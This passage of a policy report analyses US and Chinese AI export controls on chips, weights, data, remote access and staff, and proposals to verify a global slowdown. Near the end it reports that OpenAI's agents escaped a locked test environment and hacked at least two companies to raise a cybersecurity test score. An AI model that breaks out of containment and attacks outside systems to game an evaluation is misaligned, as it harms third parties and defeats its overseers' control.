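2. **The weights.** The company had to store them on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach it only through a narrow, carefully reviewed connection.
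3. **The staff.** The operator had to vet everyone with access and run a program to detect insider threats. It had to exclude people under US sanctions and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. Former employees of companies based there needed extra checks.

For a two-terabyte model, the six-month test works out to about 127 kilobytes a second. Almost any useful connection is faster, so in practice nearly all access would have had to go through the narrow connection.

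The vetting was based on people's employers and continuing ties, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen at an American or allied company also didn't need a license to work with the weights. The rule therefore avoided some of the harm that excluding Chinese researchers would do to American labs.

### How the parts worked together

The exemption for small buyers would have been risky without controls on model weights. A buyer could import 1,700 H100s a year, which would take almost five years to train a model at the threshold but could run 42 copies of a stolen one, at 40 chips per copy. The chip controls also supported the weight controls. BIS argued that people who couldn't get the weights couldn't replace them either, because training their own model would take thousands of advanced chips.

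The rule also barred approved data centers from training a model above the threshold for a company based outside the allied group, though they could rent out chips for inference. BIS told American cloud providers that if they trained such a model for the US subsidiary of one of these companies, they should ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad.

The government could use access to chips to enforce the other requirements. Data center operators badly want chips, so the government could demand audits, guards and staff vetting in return. An operator that failed to protect model weights or vet its staff could lose its approved status, and with it the right to import more chips. Approved operators also had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, which would have helped officials notice missing ones.

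These requirements barely applied to the labs' main stores of weights. The weights control required a license to export a model but not to store it in the United States, so it set no security standard for labs that kept their weights there.

### Support and opposition

Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened, including a smaller exemption for chip purchases made without a license. It also proposed letting capped countries with secure data centers buy more chips. Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, saw the rule as a way to use America's lead in chips to spread better security abroad.

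The rule's opponents included chip and AI executives, who said it would hold back development, and European Union officials, who feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies. A company in Warsaw would have faced limits that its competitor in Berlin would not have, although both operate in the EU's single market.

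Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries unsure of their supply of American chips would turn to China. China had few chips to offer at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But Smith's concern was still reasonable, because a government planning data centers for the next 15 years also cares about who can supply chips later.

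The companies' positions matched their interests. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft builds data centers around the world, so the caps would have cost both of them business. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and sells few products that the caps would have affected.

### How the rule ended

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The bureau said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Most of the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, although people often describe it as rescinded in May 2025.

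The announcement caused confusion about which chip controls still applied. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026 to clear this up. Under a requirement dating from 2023, exporters still needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in another country. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the decision not to enforce affected only controls based on a chip's destination, and only in deals that involved no such company. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy H100s without a license, but it could rent them.

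Because the government had combined the controls in one rule, a single announcement suspended the caps, the weights control, the building standards and the staff vetting. The 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers survived because it was separate, and so did the Justice Department's rule on personal data, which had taken effect a month earlier. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

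### The remote access rule of November 2026

For years, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This let a Chinese company that couldn't import H100s rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing chip controls. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The bureau also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan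 (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before.

The rule still doesn't define renting as an export. Instead, it controls what happens to the chips. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

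12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out training a frontier model at one site. But 758 chips like those DeepSeek used could complete the final training run of its V3 model in about five months, or run about 19 copies of a model that needs 40 chips per copy.

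**Linked data centers.** An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several of its buildings. Data centers count as one if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000. It would struggle to train one large model across those sites because data would move between them too slowly, but it could easily run separate copies of a finished model, since the copies don't need to communicate. The rule therefore probably restricts training more than inference.

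The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. For example, a data center in Thailand that bought chips to serve local banks would need a license to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese lab, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. US export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that this rule has no such exemption, so it still covers a controlled chip inside a foreign-made server.

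Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The government can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but it can refuse to let the operator import newer ones, so the threat should work best on operators that plan to expand or upgrade.

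Companies do much of the work of enforcing the rule. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns or controls them, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer can hide its ownership behind several layers of companies.

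Stan reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, such as software that chooses a viewer's next video. This exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model, and the data center operator would have to check that a customer wasn't also training one.

### Five more countries

The rule also restores a license requirement for advanced chip exports to the countries that BIS had covered since 2023, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in these five countries without a license if the supplier files monthly reports.

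Malaysia has the most to lose from closer scrutiny, which analysts warn could slow the growth of its data center industry. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government has told data centers to comply with the US rules. The US government has threatened import restrictions and further license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

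The Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most of the world in case chips leaked from somewhere. The new license requirement concentrates on countries where officials think chips are leaking, which gives far fewer countries reason to object. But smugglers and people who rent chips can move to countries outside the list, and the government will then have to keep adding countries to it.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it hasn't approved is a controlled AI chip, unless the factory or packaging company shows otherwise. The new rule gives these companies fewer ways to show that a chip isn't controlled, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

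Finally, it deletes item 4E091 and most of the other Diffusion Rule provisions, but keeps the one that extends US jurisdiction worldwide to foreign-made advanced chips that use American technology.

### Who controls each lever now

| Lever | Under the Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | BIS, through licenses and caps | BIS, through licenses based on the destination and the buyer's headquarters |
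| Remote access | BIS, for training above 10^26 operations | BIS, above 12,000,000 TPP for companies from embargoed countries |
| Closed weights | BIS, through licenses and security standards abroad | The developers |
| Open weights | Developers free to publish | Developers free to publish |
| Model outputs | The developers | The developers |
| Sensitive personal data | Outside the rule | The Justice Department |
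| People | Vetting at secured sites abroad | Mostly employers; BIS for some work on Chinese chips |

The closest remaining thing to a combined control applies to chip sales to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 revision, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it has a low enough total processing performance (TPP) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets the bandwidth limit, at 4,800 gigabytes a second.

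The sale also comes with security conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's capabilities. The exporter must check the customer and the physical security of the site, verify restrictions on remote access and model weight transfers, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions cover chips, weights and remote access together, but only after the chips are in China, where American officials can do little to check whether the buyer complies.

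### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering whether to add stricter chip controls to its annual defense bill. Members had introduced several proposals over the previous two years, and any that don't pass by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse:

- The **Remote Access Security Act**, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit legal power over remote access. The bureau could then regulate the rental itself, without having to rely on how someone uses an exported chip.
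- The **Chip Security Act** would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, which would help officials find smuggled ones.
- The **GAIN AI Act** would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries.
- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales.

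All four concern chips or access to them. The bill on model theft described earlier would have the government help fight distillation by sanctioning foreign companies, but it would not set security standards for American labs. None of these bills would recreate the Diffusion Rule's link between getting chips and protecting weights.

### What the separation loses

The government has given up a useful way to make companies protect model weights. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company that wanted to store frontier weights in Malaysia had to audit the site, limit outgoing data and vet the staff. Under the new rule, the same company can receive chips there without a license, and the export rules no longer set a security standard for the weights it stores there, so the company decides how well to protect them.

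Nobody is now responsible for adjusting one control when another changes. If the remote access rule works, stealing or distilling an American model will become more attractive, so weight security should tighten at the same time. BIS can tighten the chip rules but no longer has a rule on weights. Anthropic or OpenAI may not know how much a new chip rule has increased a rival's incentive to steal their models.

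Losing the license requirement for model weights matters less than losing the conditions on storage and staff that came with it. Labs rarely want to hand over their most valuable asset, and a license requirement doesn't prevent theft. The conditions would have made theft harder. A separate law could impose them on every lab, including those in the United States, where the Diffusion Rule's weights control didn't apply.

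The events of May 2025 showed that separate rules also have an advantage. A president can relax controls on chip sales as part of a trade deal without suspending the protection of personal data. An ideal arrangement might keep the rules legally separate but have one office compare their effects and recommend changes.

BIS could restore part of the bargain without Congress by making weight security a condition of the licenses it grants to foreign data centers. But it could not impose that condition on American companies building in Malaysia or the other four added countries, because they would not need a license, and American companies own most of the valuable weights.

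## China: controls on algorithms, data and key staff

While the United States uses chip controls to limit China's access to hardware, China's own controls mainly stop algorithms, data and people who know how to build models from leaving the country. These controls do little to slow American labs, which are already ahead. They do more to stop China's best AI companies and engineers from being acquired or hired away by richer American firms.

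### Algorithms and the export catalogue

China's regulations on technology imports and exports define a technology export as any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes transfers made by selling a patent, sharing a trade secret or providing a technical service.

China's Commerce Ministry and Science Ministry keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. In the 2008 edition, each entry has a name, a code containing J for prohibited or X for restricted, and "control points" that describe which parts of the technology it covers. The AI entries describe technology in words, with no numerical threshold such as total processing performance, so officials have more room to decide what the entries cover.

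In August 2020 the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years. They added speech recognition and similar technologies to the restricted list, along with "personalized information push services based on data analysis". That phrase describes the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its US business. The ministries kept the entry on recommendation software when they cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023, and again when they added methods of making battery materials in July 2025.

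A company that wants to export a restricted technology goes through four steps:

1. It applies to the commerce department of its province.
2. Officials review the technology and the effect on trade, and have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent.
3. Only then may the company negotiate in earnest with the foreign buyer and sign a contract.
4. It submits the signed contract, and officials have 15 working days to grant or refuse the license. The contract has no force until they grant it.

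The government can therefore refuse twice, and the first refusal can come before the parties have agreed on a price.

ByteDance applied for a license in September 2020, while negotiating with Oracle and Walmart. That deal lapsed after American courts blocked Trump's ban on TikTok and President Biden withdrew it. Congress passed a new law in 2024 that required a sale, and Trump, back in office, postponed its enforcement several times. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, Chinese officials said that the two governments had agreed on a solution that included licensing the algorithm, and that Beijing would review the technology export under Chinese law.

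The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15% of the joint venture that now runs TikTok's US service, and ByteDance owns 19.9%. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud.

China's control thus helped ByteDance keep ownership of its algorithm, though the Americans got to use it. Nearly five and a half years passed between the catalogue entry and the deal, but American courts and elections account for much of that time. The control also denied the United States very little, because Meta and YouTube already had recommendation software good enough to compete with TikTok's.

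### Sending data abroad

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, gives special protection to "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. A company that illegally sends such data abroad can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and lose its business license.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, carries out security assessments of data transfers. A rule from March 2024 sets the thresholds, which count everyone whose data a company has sent abroad since January 1 of the year:

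| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | Neither |
| Sensitive personal data, such as health records, on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
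| Sensitive personal data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |

Operators of critical infrastructure in China need an assessment before sending any amount of personal data abroad. The rule exempts some routine transfers, such as the details a traveler gives to book a foreign hotel. These requirements apply to transfers to any country, while the US Justice Department's rule on personal data covers only six countries.

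The same rules can obstruct distillation, because a lab that forwards its users' questions to an American model is sending data abroad. In September 2026 Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this with Claude. The CAC has not announced the inquiry that reportedly followed, and The Information based its report on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), the CAC summoned all seven labs that Anthropic had named, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned their staff. By September 22 it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

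Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relayed the same report, adds that officials visited both companies' offices. The officials reportedly worry that military, police and company data reached an American firm. Israel's Ynet reports that some of the forwarded questions contained information related to military sites. These reports do not establish that either company broke the law.

According to the Ukrainian site Internetua, Anthropic said that the forwarded text included names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of users, in at least twelve languages. That number of users is far below the 100,000 people at which ordinary personal data starts to need a contract. But a single item of important data would have required a security assessment, so the content of the questions probably matters more than their number. This may be why the regulator is less interested in Alibaba,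 which had by far the largest distillation campaign. Stan quotes a reporter from The Information, who says that the examples in Anthropic's report drew attention to the other two.

Even strict enforcement of the data rules would not affect most distillation. Anthropic said that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If that pace held from May to July, Moonshot forwarded about 2.8 million requests, or 12% of its total of 23 million. A lab can avoid the data rules by sending Claude questions that its own staff or software made up.

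### Exit bans and travel approval

The export catalogue applies to transfers, not to travel by engineers who might make them once abroad. Travel limits fill that gap. China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also needed approval before going abroad, as recounted in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026).

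China's new rules on leaving and entering the country took effect on September 15, 2026. Under Article 4, the Commerce Ministry and other departments can forbid Chinese citizens to leave if they break export control or technology export rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The same article limits bans for illegal border crossing and for crimes abroad to between six months and three years, but the Chinese text that Xinhua published sets no limit on bans for technology violations.

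Article 6 requires officials to tell a banned person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to appeal. They may withhold this notice if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases easily fit that exception, so some engineers may not learn of a ban until they are at the airport.

吳 describes the rules as the legal basis for the wider travel limits that followed, but the technology paragraph covers only people who have broken a rule. It doesn't require other engineers to ask permission to travel abroad. The reported approval system may rest on an older law that lets departments stop anyone whose departure could endanger national security, or only on instructions to employers.

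The CAC said that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). According to an official explanation reposted by Webull, some people had gone abroad and then illegally transferred technology. But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the activities in question "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

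On September 28, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources who said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people over time. Newtalk, a Taiwanese outlet, said in its summary of the report that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted executive's family. Controlling relatives' travel makes it harder for a whole family to emigrate, because an executive allowed to take a business trip has to leave the relatives behind.

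### How China undid the sale of Manus

China used several of these powers together against Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders. Its software carries out tasks such as market research without step-by-step instructions. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. Meta announced the purchase that December, for more than $2 billion.

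| Legal power | Whom officials used it on | What they did | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology export and overseas investment rules | Manus and other startups that had moved abroad | Investigated whether they had broken the rules | The Commerce Ministry announced a review of the Manus deal; unnamed sources described the wider investigations |
| Exit ban | Manus's chief executive | Stopped him from leaving China in March 2026 | Press reports |
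| Security review of foreign investment | Meta and Manus | Forbade the deal on April 27, 2026 and ordered both sides to reverse it | Official decision |

An office at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, made the decision. It found that the deal posed security risks that no conditions could remove, according to ifeng's *Manus：将恢复以独立公司的形式运营* (2026). This was the first time China had publicly blocked a foreign takeover of an AI company under its investment security rules. ifeng's article concludes that a company can't escape review by changing where it is registered or moving its team.

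It was not obvious that China had legal authority over a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one, and Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. But China had leverage over both companies, because Manus's chief executive was reportedly in China and unable to leave, and Chinese advertisers provide roughly a tenth of Meta's revenue. Singapore did not defend the companies, and one of its ministers said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

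*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus by mid-June. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again and would delete user data generated after December 29, 2025.

Officials could reverse the acquisition and have the data deleted, but Meta's engineers had spent more than five months working with their new colleagues and could keep what they had learned. That knowledge may have been the most valuable part of the deal. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, including Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, so Meta was buying a team and its methods more than model weights.

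### Coordination and its limits

The Manus case shows an advantage of putting every control under one party-state. Within four months of the sale, different agencies had reportedly held the chief executive, examined the technology transfer and blocked the purchase. In the United States, nobody can order all the agencies and labs with equivalent controls to act against one company.

Central control hasn't made Chinese policy consistent, however. Government documents encourage distillation, while the internet regulator is investigating two labs over how they did it. Centralization also exposes all the controls to the same political risk, because leaders who can tighten them can loosen them just as quickly. Beijing allowed the TikTok license while it was negotiating with Washington over trade, and it could offer other permissions in the same way.

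The regime is costly for founders. Selling to a large American company is one of the main ways to get rich from a startup, and the Manus decision makes such a sale much less likely for anyone who starts in China. New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect on July 1 and increased official scrutiny of overseas deals (Cheng, 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*). Investors will presumably pay less for a share in a company that they can't sell freely.

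Travel limits can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg's report suggests that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Suppose the limits stop 20 senior researchers a year from moving abroad, but raise the share of graduates who leave to start work elsewhere from 10% to 11%. If there are 5,000 graduates a year, China loses 50 more beginners annually. It may still gain at first, because the senior researchers know more, but some of those 50 would have been running labs ten years later.

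Recruitment from abroad suffers for the same reason. The controls can't restrict a Chinese researcher in California unless he or she returns, so one who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether taking it would mean giving up the freedom to leave China again.

### Published weights

China's labs publish much of what these controls are supposed to protect. DeepSeek, for example, releases model weights that anyone can download. Its engineers may need permission to travel abroad, and such limits still protect its training methods, which the weights don't fully reveal.

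Officials have considered closing this gap. In the month or so before early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the limits might apply only to future models and that officials had not decided whether to introduce them. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offenses, and restricting who can fund AI startups. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, also reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

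Chinese legal experts had outlined one possible system in May. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

Access limits can be hard to apply even to closed models. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government relaxed the order.

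So far, Beijing has not stopped developers from releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it could, and must therefore have judged the risk of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable, so Webster reads the speech as a sign that the leadership hasn't settled its position on open releases.

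Open releases bring China foreign users, goodwill and possibly business for its cloud companies. They also help labs that are short of chips, because a lab that can't serve millions of users while training its next model can publish the weights and let others run them on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore be one reason Chinese labs publish their models, and publishing them weakens China's controls on know-how.

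Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, because the state already watches the platforms they would have to organize on. A serious hacking threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to change it. Webster wrote before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far more capable at hacking than Kimi K3, but Moonshot was still free to publish the newer model's weights in November.

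## Proposals that combine controls to slow AI development everywhere

A few proposals would use controls to slow every AI developer, including those in the proposer's own country. The United States and China, by contrast, each use their controls to restrict what the other can get. No government will hold back its own companies for long if it suspects that others are cheating, so an agreement to slow everyone needs inspections as well as limits.

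### A draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft that borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, relied mainly on a worldwide limit on computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has since drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which also restricts research. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They fear it would otherwise cause human extinction, and they expect the halt might have to last for decades.

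The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 operations. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in the US rule on model weights, and training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations as the ceiling would allow. People could keep using existing models.

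To enforce these limits, member governments would locate the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and have inspectors monitor how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would take five years to perform 10^24 operations and 18 days to perform 10^22.

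Existing chips would be hard to find, and one objection is that new chips will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, not on their share of the world's total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit in seven hours.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had done banned research.

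Countries that stayed out of the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could respond to a dangerous project with diplomacy and sanctions, then with measures to disrupt it. But a country that quit would still have its chips and could start training quickly. If members instead destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them because that would also end the safe uses of AI.

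### Why limiting chips would not be enough

AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so a limit on one leaves progress free to continue through the other. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would, in about 4.2 years, take

10^24 ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10^22

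At that point nobody would need approval to train it, and the 16 chips that anyone may keep could train it in 18 days. Eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

The decline may be slower for models this small. If efficiency improves only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small-scale training, the same decline would take about 11 years.

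Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Governments could anticipate steady progress and lower the limits, but a jump might give them no warning. A very different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

The research ban is therefore meant to keep the chip limits effective. The chip limits would also make the research ban more effective, because researchers who can't run large experiments may miss improvements that only work at large scale.

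The draft assumes that no existing model is too dangerous to run. If one could cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive checks. The assumption looks weaker than it did in November 2025, because Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research. A company could use its chips to run existing models, which the draft allows, and have those models search for better algorithms, which it forbids. An inspector who could only distinguish training from inference would not detect the violation.

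### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how one government could check another's compliance with rules on AI. Developers would confidentially report which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

1. The developer really did the work it reported.
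2. That work followed the rules.
3. Known data centers did no unreported work.
4. There are no hidden data centers.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three observe the chips and three rely on people:

| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip's record of what it has run | The maker or owner may have tampered with the chip | Basic versions exist; secure ones need years of work |
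| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs research and testing |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical signs | Small violations can hide in the measurement error | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
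| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence | Already in use |

The chip layer uses secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can record what the chip does and sign the record with a key that the owner can't read or replace.

The sensor layer resembles nuclear accounting. Power meters help inspectors estimate how much computing a data center has done. Separate, trusted chips repeat part of the reported work to check whether the results match. If the confirmed work falls short of the estimated total, some computing is unaccounted for.

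A complete layer has a way to check all four items on the list. A violator therefore has to get past all six layers, but only on one item. If each layer independently misses half of all violations, six layers together miss 1.6%. But suppose that only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can find hidden data centers. A violator who builds one then escapes 25% of the time, however good the other checks are. (A violator could also divide the work between a hidden site and a known one, keeping each part too small to count. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower to allow for this.)

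The layers that rely on people may also fail together. At the same miss rate of 50% each, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence would together miss 12.5% of violations if they failed independently. If every team loyal enough to keep quiet would also lie in interviews, the first two would act as a single layer, and 25% of violations would be missed.

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari describes several possible designs for on-chip devices. Adapting the H100's existing operation counters would be cheapest, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's software. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would be harder to fool, though it might slow the chip down. Another design spreads 10,000 small locks across the chip. Each would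 use fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100.

None of this would be enough for MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on small users, but two thousand H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues also think governments probably can't hold AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification mainly to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before similar models spread. MIRI's draft tries to stop that improvement by restricting research, so it needs checks that reach much further.

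### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival states restrain each other with threats. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

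The plan would use more familiar controls, chip tracking and model weight security, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. It therefore includes at least two types of control, but uses them mainly against actors that threats of sabotage may not deter. It would also have states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, so it would restrain the most threatening projects without slowing development everywhere.

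Deterrence doesn't need a treaty, but a government has to find out what its rival is doing and decide when a project has become intolerable, and a false alarm could start a war. Sabotage may also come too late, since destroying a data center doesn't remove weights already copied elsewhere. MIRI's draft also allows members to disrupt a dangerous project, but only after they have tried inspections and milder penalties.

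### Proposals for American labs

In 2026, pressure to slow down also came from inside the leading labs. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

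A week later, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not propose restrictions on chips, model weights, data or personnel.

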